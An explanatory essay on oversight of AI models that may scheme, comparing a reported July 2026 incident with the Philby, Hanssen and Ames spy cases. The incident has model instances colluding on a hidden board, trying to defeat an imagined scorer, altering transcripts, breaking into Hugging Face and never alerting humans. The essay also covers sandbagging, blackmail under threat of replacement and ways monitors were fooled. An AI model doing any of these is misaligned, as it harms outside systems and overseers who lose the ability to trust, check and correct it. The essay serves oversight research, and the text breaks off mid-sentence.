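In July 2026, model instances that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they obtained the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the instances' written reasoning, but had to rely on one of the models involved to read most of this material.

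The investigators' only payment was about $400,000 worth of free access to that model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also admit that the possibility of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their editorial decisions.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which gives each instance a program with a known weakness. The instance must retrieve a hidden piece of data using only that weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Instances with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and noticed signs of other instances. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help where others could read it. Three hours later,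 53 instances had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 instances had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the instances had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They did not simply submit these answers, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat this scorer, but OpenAI was not using one, so they could have got full marks at once. The many instances on the board did not correct the mistake, because they had read the same paper and reached the same conclusion.

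One instance with a large computing budget became the main organiser. It took over the notes of another instance, which had the same task and had started the board, and sent out hundreds of assignments. The investigators traced the work of 30 randomly chosen instances and found that nine had received assignments that originated with the organiser.

On 11 July the group turned to Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, and some instances also looked for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Early the next day, many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

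### How many joined, and why?

About 700 instances took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands, and if it launched 20,000 or more, the attackers were at most about 3.5 per cent of the total. That share is a downwardly biased estimate of how likely a typical instance would be to join such an attack, because most instances never used the board and might have joined if they had. Of the 533 instances that were active on the board during the main phase and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, some perhaps only briefly. This figure is biased upwards, because instances usually found the board while trying to cheat, so those on it were already willing to break some rules.

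The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 instances that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as showing an interest in the scorer and 21 as showing a wish to help other instances. The investigators did not check these labels in detail. Many instances recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

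Some instances risked their own tasks for the group. Organisers recruited volunteers for experiments that might crash a volunteer's run or make its task unwinnable, and pressured those that hesitated. One volunteer with a very large remaining budget was reluctant at first because ending its run would throw away its chance of success. It eventually agreed, reasoning that its chance was perhaps already close to zero, so a "sacrifice" was rational.

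That reasoning makes the self-sacrifice look less remarkable. Many volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had little budget left or thought they had disqualified themselves by seeing the answer too early. But instances also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any instance trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

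Instances had altered records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those the investigators read. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the written reasoning behind them always concerned the automated scorer, never human readers. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler alterations.

No instance told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six instances that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. An employer who relied on colleagues to report a traitor would have received no warning from these instances.

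### Did the instances act as one?

These numbers make the group look more united than it was. One instance looked at the activity aimed at Hugging Face, judged it malicious and stayed out. Another kept its stolen access but decided not to delete or restart anything. A third suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data and invited objections. One instance objected that the email was a form of manipulation, even though it had itself discovered how to get into Hugging Face, and the third instance dropped the idea. Instances with the same weights can therefore disagree about which actions are acceptable.

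The instances also got in each other's way by duplicating work, ignoring requests to wait and overwriting one another's files. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Others posted under the wrong name, and on 13 July some began to sign their messages so that readers could verify the sender. One instance proposed a line of experiments but cancelled its own just before submitting, because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others. The group never found a general way past the scorer it imagined, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted.

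About 95 per cent of the instances ran on an unreleased research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Cooperation therefore did not require identical weights, although both models came from the same company. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the models to work with others in some situations. The models may have treated the board as another such situation.

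The instances also had reason to cooperate without sharing a hidden purpose. Each was trying to get a good score, many had impossible tasks, and a general method of cheating would have helped them all. Unrelated models, or people, might have cooperated for the same reason. But shared weights may have made cooperation easier. Newcomers often understood messages that seemed too terse to understand, and the investigators suggest that similar models working on similar tasks had enough in common to fill the gaps.

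This was serious misconduct, but little of it resembles scheming. These instances broke the rules within hours rather than behaving well to win trust, and their stated aim was to pass the test they had been given. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about deceiving people. The clearest were innocent-looking labels on harmful material sent to Hugging Face. The investigation did not cover whether the same instances would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training.

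Spies who meet by accident have to decide whether the stranger is a colleague or a trap, and a careful one would say nothing. In the incident, most instances that found the board joined in quickly, and none began signing messages until more than four days after the first was posted. If OpenAI had used compartmentation to keep the instances apart, they could not have divided the work, passed on their notes or recruited volunteers. But those with impossible tasks had started looking for ways to cheat before they knew anyone else was there, so separating them would not have changed that.

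## What if the model is more capable than the people overseeing it?

Keeping instances apart does not help overseers judge any one of them, and a single capable insider can mislead a whole service. Kim Philby misled MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, for years. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, and he joined MI6 in 1940. According to a review published by the CIA, MI6 chose him in June 1944 to run its new section for counterintelligence against the Soviet Union. In August 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey, offered to name several Soviet spies, including one in counterintelligence. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who warned Moscow, and the Soviets seized and executed Volkov.

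Philby came under suspicion in 1951, when two of his fellow spies fled to Moscow. That December a barrister working for MI5, the security service, questioned him in an interview whose transcript fills 89 pages. The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* reports that Philby often had no answer, but he admitted nothing. Jim Skardon, MI5's most renowned interrogator, had already got a confession from the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. After questioning Philby, he found him "more of an enigma than ever", according to The Independent's *MI5 files*. The subjects Skardon expected to worry Philby had little effect, and he thought Philby's calm might be a sign of complete innocence. He expected the case to wait for new evidence. Proof emerged only in 1962, and Philby's confession the following January was partial and partly false.

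The Soviets misjudged Philby too. According to the New York Review of Books, Moscow repeatedly suspected him and the other four Cambridge spies of being double agents, though Philby was loyal to the Soviets and had deceived the British into trusting him. Yuri Modin, who handled the group for the KGB from 1948 to 1951, said decades later that nobody, including the KGB, had ever seen Philby's true self. The case is evidence against the belief, which intelligence services like to hold, that an experienced handler can read his agent.

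So overseers have been outwitted before, but both services knew roughly what a person could do. Philby could not read every file in MI6 overnight or hold a thousand conversations at once. Redwood Research points out that the range of what a person can do is widening, because spies can now get help from AI. A model may go beyond that range altogether. It may be more skilled at a task, work faster and produce more, know more about how investigators have caught insiders, or have abilities its overseers have not discovered.

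### Better arguments, or more of them?

A model that could persuade its overseers would have less need to hide from them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group had a neutral chat about something else.

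The human debaters were in a good position to do well. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
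| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their score was about one point higher with the coaching, but the difference could be due to chance.

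Most of the AI's lead came from writing more text in less time. The debaters, some of the best in the world, took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The estimated difference between its performance and that of the coached debaters was then zero, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 points either way.

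Hackenburg and colleagues also found that participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was barely related to the share of the partner's claims that were false, which bears directly on reading an agent. The correlation was only 0.05, so falsehoods accounted for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in suspicion. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

These participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and an overseer who suspects a model of scheming should be harder to persuade. The researchers raise the possibility that a model could sway its own auditors, but they did not test it. The effects had also faded after five to ten months, when the AI's shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' was too small to detect. But this fading does little to protect an overseer who must decide on a request the same day. In the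 fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity straight after the chat. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Overseers can act on the result about speed by limiting how many words a model may write to the person who approves its requests. A limit would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

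### How long a job can a model do?

METR measures a model's skill by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements beyond that are unreliable with its current tasks. Wiblin (2026), presenting METR's research on the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that the best models now finish almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. Once a model passes nearly every test in a set, the set can no longer measure how good it is.

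A model can have a long time horizon without superhuman skill, since people can do these tasks too, but longer tasks take longer to check. If an overseer needs a tenth of the original working time to check a job, a 20-hour job takes two hours to check, and the overseer can check 20 of them in a 40-hour week. Twenty instances of the model working in parallel could finish 20 such jobs at once.

The tasks also favour what models do best. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, for which METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Models could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. Some apparently successful runs on long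 tasks also involved cheating, so high scores need checking too.

### Who reads 70,000 messages?

In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 instances sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. At a minute each, these would take one person about 1,170 hours to read, or 29 working weeks. The transcripts are far longer. Many run to several million fragments of text, but even if the 1,300 or so transcripts averaged only one million, or about 750,000 words, one person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years.

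Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than they could check thoroughly, so they had to take much of it on trust. They caught some of its errors only after a long delay. It often adopted the viewpoint of the instance whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable about deception. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected it if it had.

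MI6 put itself in a similar position when it gave Philby the Volkov case, although it did not know he was a suspect. Wijk and colleagues knew their model was a suspect but used it anyway, because they could not have done the work in time without it. They believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes.

Random checks help with some of this. If overseers check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no errors, the error rate is probably no more than about one in 100, by the 3/*n* rule. But random checks can easily miss rare, important items. Suppose that five of the 70,000 messages are essential to understanding the whole affair and the model leaves them out. An overseer who reads 1,000 messages at random, which takes about 17 hours, has only a 7 per cent chance of seeing any of the five.

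Overseers can also plant material they know is incriminating and see whether the model reports it. Wiblin calls this the main reason to think a company can use a model to watch other instances of itself. He adds that companies have not yet done such testing at scale, because most do not yet consider collusion a problem. Like any staged test, this works only if the model does not realise it is being tested.

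### Has the model learned from captured spies?

Philby knew how MI6 looked for spies because he ran part of the search. One officer who joined his section had earlier heard a defector describe a Soviet spy who resembled Philby, and he moved her to other work. A model can learn about investigations from its training data, which may cover every published spy case. Reuters' *Secret UK files detailing confessions of Cambridge Five spies released* (2025) reported that MI5's files on Philby and others had become public that January. Developers can train later models on such accounts.

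So far, models seem to make poor use of this reading. METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses in its monitoring. Wiblin reports that the researcher drew up 16 strategies that would have worked against the monitoring and 16 that would not, and that Anthropic's best internal models could hardly tell which were which. The set is small, so the result rules out expertise but not modest ability. If each strategy counts as one question, a model needs about 22 right out of 32 before overseers can be fairly sure that it is not guessing, and a model able to judge 60 per cent of strategies correctly would usually score lower.

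Models also made obvious mistakes when METR had them try to escape notice, such as giving incoherent justifications. One likely reason is that they get little chance to practise hiding. Models improve fastest when they can try repeatedly and see how well each attempt worked, but a spy who makes one bad mistake may not get another attempt. Training could still provide that practice because, as Wiblin notes, it rewards deception whenever a model cheats and still appears to have solved the problem.

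Some models already seem to consider how their work will look. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a model that came across the answer key to its own test and deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal it had seen the key.

### Abilities that nobody has found

Doing badly on a test on purpose is called *sandbagging*. Sandbagging matters because developers decide how many precautions a model needs partly by testing what it can do. A high score proves that a model has an ability, but a model with a low score may lack the ability or be hiding it. Redwood Research also worries about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain things during training so that training never brings them out.

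A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, can give itself away by scoring too low. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random should get about 25 right. If a model gets ten or fewer, it almost certainly recognised the right answers and avoided them, because guessing would produce a score that low less than once in 1,000 tests. A more careful sandbagger would aim for 25, or copy the mistakes of a weaker model.

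*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested how well people can detect careful sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. One team prepared five models, training some to underperform in certain tests and others to act as decoys that kept their full ability but were meant to confuse the investigators. A second team tried to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, but could not reliably tell them apart. The first team knew the answer because it had given the sandbagging models a password that restored full performance, which overseers of an ordinary model don't have.

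Overseers can train the model further on correct answers and watch how fast it improves. A model that already has an ability should recover it faster than a model without it could learn it. But some models may learn a new ability just as quickly, so a sudden improvement doesn't prove sandbagging.

Overseers can also miss abilities that no model is hiding. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the instances on the message board reached goals that a single instance of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Testing one instance at a time would not have revealed this.

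A handler faces a milder version of the problem. A human agent may hide that he speaks Russian or can pick a lock, but any skill he hides is one that people can have. The possibility of sandbagging also casts some doubt on METR's reassuring results, since a scheming model that wanted to seem harmless would pretend that it could not tell good strategies from bad. Nothing published suggests that this happened, and METR relied on many kinds of evidence, but low scores alone cannot rule it out.

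### Do overseers have to be cleverer?

MI5's interrogators never outwitted Philby. Evidence he did not control revealed his guilt, and a service with such evidence does not need an interrogator cleverer than the spy. Overseers of a model have further advantages, because they choose the situation it works in, keep the records, and can use weaker but more trusted models to read those records.

METR's researcher at Anthropic provided some evidence for the value of records when he played the part of a hostile model. He disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that they would have caught him almost at once if they could also have read his notes and brainstorming. A person can keep such thoughts to himself, but the most advanced models METR studied still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for the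 models of the time to do what he had done.

METR judged that models at these companies could plausibly start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of instances running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if people made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. Its conclusion also assumes that somebody is investigating. The instances in the July incident used their message board for days, and OpenAI has since disclosed that its models had been using unsanctioned boards during training since May.

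How far overseers can fall behind a model and still catch it depends on how many steps the harm requires. Suppose the gap is so wide that they notice only one bad act in ten. A model that needs 20 acts will still get caught about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), but a model that needs only one will succeed 90 per cent of the time. The 88 per cent figure holds only if each act gives overseers an independent chance to notice. If the model uses an ability they don't know about, they may miss all 20 acts for the same reason.

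*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how often weaker AI systems succeeded in overseeing stronger ones in games, as the gap in ability between them grew. It expressed the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points higher can expect to take ten of every eleven points at stake. At a gap of 400 in general ability, the overseers succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in a debating game, where they could listen to an argument. They succeeded much less often in games where they had to find something hidden: 13.5 per cent of the time in Mafia, a party game about identifying secret killers, 10 per cent in a game about sabotaged code and 9.4 per cent in a war game. They did worse still against stronger systems.

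At that gap, the argument that overseers need not be cleverer than the model is weak for most of these games. Nobody has measured the gap at which it fails for a real organisation. A security team has logs, outside evidence and the power to stop the work, and no formula converts a party-game rating into the gap between that team and a model. Researchers could look for that point by giving overseers work from increasingly capable models, some of it sabotaged, and recording when the overseers stop finding the sabotage. If the models were deliberately underperforming, though, the test would overestimate how capable a model the overseers could handle.

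## Can a model be caught, paid or deterred in the ways that work on human agents?

Like MI5 with Philby, American spy-hunters later needed evidence that the spy did not control. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the FBI spent years pursuing a CIA employee instead. The FBI found no conclusive evidence against him but still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report naming him as a significant KGB spy. During that search, it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own staff until it received information identifying Hanssen in late 2000.

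A Russian source provided the information and eventually received $7 million, according to a historian interviewed in LAist's *Robert Hanssen a brief history*. The file the FBI obtained did not name Hanssen, but it came with a recording of his voice and a bag with his fingerprints on it.

Aldrich Ames's wealth exposed him as a spy inside the CIA, but slowly. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1994) recounts that a colleague reported him in November 1989 for living beyond his means. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage, but then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. The inquiry stopped again after Ames passed a polygraph in 1991 and a CIA officer in Bogotá sent a report that seemed to confirm that his wife's family was rich.

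When investigators returned to Ames's finances in 1992, they matched many of his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official. A rich family could explain the money but not the timing of the deposits. Between April 1985 and November 1993, Ames spent at least $1,397,300, more than four times his take-home pay. But unexplained wealth alone can mislead investigators. One of the investigators had earlier spent a year on another CIA employee whose money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance.

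Recruiting sources on the other side was no more dependable. In 1987 the CIA and FBI began trying to recruit Soviet officers who might know how Moscow had identified so many American sources, but the effort had produced little by the time Ames was arrested in 1994. Meanwhile, the KGB had one of its officers tell the CIA that careless work had exposed five of the cases Ames had betrayed, and the CIA spent much of the next two years analysing the story. A source in the right place can still succeed where years of analysis have failed, and after the Hanssen case the inspector general urged the FBI to put more resources into recruiting such sources.

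### Which of these routes lead to a model?

Martin and Mercer think the insiders who can do the most harm are those whom a capable outside power recruits and directs. But that outside power also gives investigators other people to watch, bribe or recruit. Investigators have no such people to pursue when a model acts alone on a bad goal that arose by accident in training. No foreign service has a file on the model that could be sold to them, and the model needs no salary or secret meetings that they could detect.

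Investigators also look for changes in a person's life. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turn against their organisation after joining it. In *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, Kelly gives money trouble, relationship trouble and resentment of the employer as typical causes. Ames's colleague noticed such a change because Ames had seemed to have little money before he went to Rome. A model whose weights stay fixed may have a bad disposition from the start of its deployment, which would leave investigators no earlier honest period to compare with its later behaviour. A developer that saved versions of the model during training can compare those instead.

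Unexplained use of computing power is the closest equivalent to a spy's unexplained wealth. A model that secretly ran extra instances would use processors that somebody pays for, and overseers could check whether that use coincided with particular tasks, much as investigators matched Ames's deposits to his meetings. Contact with accomplices can also leave evidence, as the message board did in the July incident. But a model can quietly do its assigned work badly without extra computing power or accomplices.

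Checking what an insider looks at works on people and should work on models. Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The FBI could have reviewed those searches, but did so only after an allegation of wrongdoing. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have singled him out for investigation and that he would have struggled to explain himself. Overseers can log every file a model opens, but a model whose job is to search everything has an innocent explanation for almost any search.

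The methods that work on human agents become useful again if someone has planted a hidden loyalty in a model. A person with access to its training might make it favour himself, his employer or a government. He may have accomplices who could talk, payments he can't explain, or altered training data on his computer. If a foreign service ordered the work, one of its officers could sell the file on the operation. Overseers who discovered the loyalty might keep the model running under close watch to learn who sends it instructions, as a service does with a double agent. That won't work if the person trained the model to wait for a particular event instead of instructions.

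### What moves a spy, and what might move a model?

Handlers have long summarised the motives for spying as MICE: money, ideology, coercion and ego. Ames fits the formula fairly well, since he wrote to his Russian contacts in June 1992 that his most immediate need was money. Hanssen fits it less well, as the inspector general attributes his first betrayal to low self-esteem, a wish to prove his cleverness, a lifelong fascination with espionage, money, and his belief that he would get away with it.

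In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Burkett argues that MICE is too crude a guide to recruiting people. He proposes *RASCLS*, which takes six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- Reciprocation: people return favours.
- Authority: they defer to those who seem entitled to give orders.
- Scarcity: they want what may soon be unavailable.
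- Commitment and consistency: they try to act in line with what they have already said or done.
- Liking: they agree more readily with people they like.
- Social proof: they copy what others are doing.

MICE lists motives for betrayal, while RASCLS lists ways a handler can persuade someone to betray and to continue. Even if models lack all four MICE motives, as Graves holds, some of the RASCLS principles may apply to them, since they learn from human writing and can respond to similar cues. In the July incident, one instance gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But two of the principles depend on earlier dealings. A handler can do someone a favour and ask for something in return months later, and a small early commitment makes a larger one easier to obtain. After a reset, a model remembers neither the favour nor the commitment. Overseers can describe an earlier favour in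 the model's context, but they could just as easily have made it up.

Kelly says that recruiting a human source takes time and skill. Overseers can try thousands of approaches on a model in an afternoon and keep the one that works best, but that approach may only make the model agree in that context without changing what it will do in another. Overseers can also retrain the model to change it more permanently, which no handler can do to a spy. They then have to find out whether training removed the unwanted goal or taught the model to hide it.

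### Did the blackmailing models have a motive?

Anthropic's blackmail experiment, reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), appears to be evidence about motive. The researchers gave models an innocuous business goal, such as promoting American industry, and varied two pressures. Company emails could reveal that the firm's plans now conflicted with that goal, or that the firm was about to replace the model. With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. With neither pressure, blackmail almost disappeared. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents.

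These rates come from an engineered situation that left the models few other ways to protect their goals. In a version where Claude Opus 4 reasoned about whether it was being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. Some third factor may have influenced both its belief and its behaviour.

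Graves summarises another explanation that Anthropic has since offered. Models learn from decades of fiction in which an AI resists being switched off, so a model in a similar situation may act as the AI in those stories does, without wanting anything. Graves thinks this makes the problem worse, because other stories in the training data could distort a model's work in ways nobody has thought to test.

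The control runs don't show whether the model was pursuing a goal or completing a story, because removing the threat and the conflict removes both the motive and the plot. Overseers could test this by changing the motive and the plot separately. In one version, the model could protect its goal without any drama, such as by submitting a routine form it isn't authorised to submit to postpone the replacement. In a second version, the affair and the dramatic deadline would remain, but blackmail would gain the model nothing. A model pursuing its goal should submit the form in the first version and leave the executive alone in the second, while a model completing a story should ignore the form and attempt the blackmail.

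Martin and Mercer give a similarly sceptical reading of an experiment in which a model traded shares on an inside tip, although it knew management disapproved, and then hid its reasons from its manager. They suggest that the model was trying to make money and missed the conclusion, obvious to most people, that it should do what management wanted. That explains the trade better than it explains the concealment. A model that gave no weight to the disapproval would have had no need to hide its reasons, although the model in the experiment might have been imitating how people behave in such stories.

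Later training results are also open to both readings. Graves reports that showing Claude examples of correct behaviour made little difference, whereas training it on the reasons for such behaviour helped much more. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations suggested that its near-zero blackmail rate depends at least partly on its recognising the scenario as fictional. The dispute matters for bargaining with a model, because payment and punishment influence only a model that chooses its actions for their consequences. A model completing a story might ignore a generous offer, or accept it because characters in stories do.

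### Could overseers buy a model's cooperation?

Intelligence services turn an enemy's human agents by offering them something better than what they have. In *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris propose trying this with models that may be scheming but are not yet capable enough to take power. Overseers would offer such a model something it wants in return for admitting its real aims or doing honest work on safety. A model with a poor chance of getting everything it wants might prefer a smaller but surer reward.

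Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of achieving something it values at 1,000, so the chance is worth 10 to it. Overseers offer it a reward worth 30 if it gives up the attempt and confesses. If the model believes with probability *p* that the offer is genuine, accepting is worth 30*p* on average. It should accept only if 30*p* is greater than 10, so *p* must be above one third.

A false offer may harm the model as well as waste its chance. If confessing to a liar also led to retraining that left the model a further 20 worse off, accepting would be worth 30*p* − 20(1 − *p*), and *p* would have to be above 60 per cent. If overseers instead raised the reward to 100, the original threshold would fall from one third to one tenth, but the model might also find the larger promise harder to believe.

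Human spies face this problem too. In July 1993 Hanssen walked up to a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage and tried to hand him a package of secrets. The offer was real, but the officer refused it, and the Russians protested to the US government, apparently because they thought the Americans had staged the approach.

Ames had much better reasons to trust the KGB than a model has to trust its overseers. By May 1989 the KGB had paid him about $1.8 million and told him in writing that it had set aside another $900,000 in Moscow. He couldn't inspect the money in Moscow, but he had already spent much of what he had received. A model that overseers reset has no such experience to rely on. Every record of past payments reaches it through its context, which the overseers can write.

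Staged tests make this worse. If overseers make *k* false offers for each real one and the model can't tell them apart, the chance that a given offer is real is only 1/(*k* + 1), as with staged opportunities. The model would then accept 30 in place of 10 only if there were fewer than two false offers for each real one. With 50, the reward would have to be worth more than 510. Yet overseers may need 50 staged opportunities for each real one to deter a model from misbehaving. They can deter it and still make credible offers only if the model can distinguish an offer from an opportunity and they never fake the offers.

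### How could a model know that an offer is real?

Finnveden's *Being Honest with AIs* (2025) argues that developers should decide in advance when they will be honest with models, and then keep to it. For example, they could reserve a phrase for statements they guarantee to be true and train models to recognise it. Overseers could still stage opportunities to misbehave, but would never use the phrase in a false offer.

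The phrase is only as trustworthy as the people who control it. A developer could train a model to trust the phrase and then use it to lie. An outsider who learned it could do the same, and one exposed lie might make later models doubt every promise. Developers would also have to give up some useful tests, because they could no longer fake a guaranteed offer to see how a model responds.

A developer could build a public record by keeping small promises to pay models and letting independent people confirm the payments. Later models would then learn of the payments from their training data, as a prospective human agent might hear that a service looks after its people. However, the developer selects that data. A model that knew that researchers had planted a fictitious study in another model's training data would have reason to doubt a history of kept promises. Accounts from many unconnected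 writers would be harder to fake, but the model still can't check that the writers are unconnected.

Overseers could also give the reward to a trust run by people outside the company, with a legal duty to spend it as agreed. This would make it harder for the company to change its mind later. It would also give someone standing to complain if the company didn't pay, since a model can't sue on its own behalf. The trust makes the promise more reliable, but the model may not find it more believable, because a model inside a sealed test can't contact the trustees and be sure that it has reached them.

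Delaying the reward would help with part of the problem. Overseers could store the model's weights and reward the model years later, when it might be able to examine the world more freely and people would know whether it had kept its side of the deal. A delayed reward suits a model that cares about the distant future, but it offers nothing to an instance that wants only a high score on its current task. Overseers could reward that instance immediately by giving it the score.

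Even when a model believes an offer, the offer can produce bad information. In 1991 a CIA officer abroad reported that a Soviet source had described a spy still working inside the agency. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says the officer probably invented the story to help his career or make money, and the story temporarily diverted the search that was closing in on Ames. A model might likewise confess to a scheme it doesn't have if confessing is rewarded. Overseers would do better to reward information they can check, such as the location of sabotaged code, than an admission alone.

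### What would count as punishment?

Hanssen told his debriefers that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection very great. He thought a meaningful financial disclosure rule would have deterred him more than any other security measure. A spy's account of himself deserves caution, but Hanssen's conduct partly supports this one. He broke off contact in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and the CIA and FBI had started a new hunt for spies. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the inspector general doubted this because both events had made detection more likely.

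A human spy can have a career, a family and his freedom to lose. A model instance ends when it finishes its task, whether or not it has behaved well, so it may lose nothing by being deleted. Retraining changes the weights that later instances will run on, and whether that matters to the present instance depends on what it cares about.

| What the instance cares about | Effect of deleting it | Effect of retraining the weights |
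|---|---|---|
| Completing its own task | A loss only if the task is unfinished | None, once the task is finished |
| Its own continued existence | A loss only if it would otherwise have kept running | None, if it will have ended by then |
| A result in the world that all copies want | Very little, while other copies carry on | A large loss if later copies stop pursuing the result |

Shulman imagines an extreme case, a war in which either of two powers can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Individuals who care about their own survival would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, so they have a strong reason not to attack. But if the attackers are copies of brain emulations that share a cause, the survivors can replace the dead with new copies on new hardware, and they regard the loss as no worse than routine deletion.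 Retaliation would deter them only if it threatened their cause.

Retraining can threaten a shared goal in that way, but the threat weakens as a model nears replacement. Suppose that each further month of the model's use is worth 1 to the goal, that the developer will replace the model in six months, and that the next model will not share the goal. Retraining the model now would set the goal back by 6, while retraining it five months from now would set the goal back by only 1. If successful misconduct would gain 60, overseers need more than 10 staged tests for each real opportunity to deter it now, and more than 60 five months from now. Hanssen was two months from mandatory retirement when the FBI arrested him, but he still had a life sentence to fear, whereas a model two months from replacement can lose only those two months of use.

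Overseers can restore some deterrence by making good treatment after retirement depend on good conduct. They might store a well-behaved model's weights for possible later use, or promise resources to a cause it favours. The punishment is then the loss of a reward, so it works only if the model believes the promise. Threats of retraining are easier to believe, since a developer that catches a model scheming has its own reasons to retrain it.

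Threats can also provoke the behavior they are meant to prevent. In Anthropic's experiment, the prospect of replacement helped push models to blackmail. A model has a reason to hide an unwanted goal if it expects to be retrained for admitting it, and little reason to behave if it expects to be replaced whatever it does. Overseers who want confessions would have to be more lenient with a model that confesses than with one they catch, without leaving a model they know is scheming in charge of anything important.

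## What does catching one instance tell overseers, and what can they do next?

Overseers who catch a model in a harmful act learn something about all its instances, even if it confesses nothing. Redwood Research argues that a single catch is therefore far more useful against scheming models than against spies. A service that arrests one spy may not notice the others, and the government behind him can plausibly deny everything. All instances of a model run on the same weights, which overseers already hold and can experiment on once they catch one instance scheming.

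Suppose overseers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is disposed to betray them. They then catch an instance in an act that such a model would commit half the time in that situation, and a harmless model 1 per cent of the time. The chance that the model is disposed to betray them rises to

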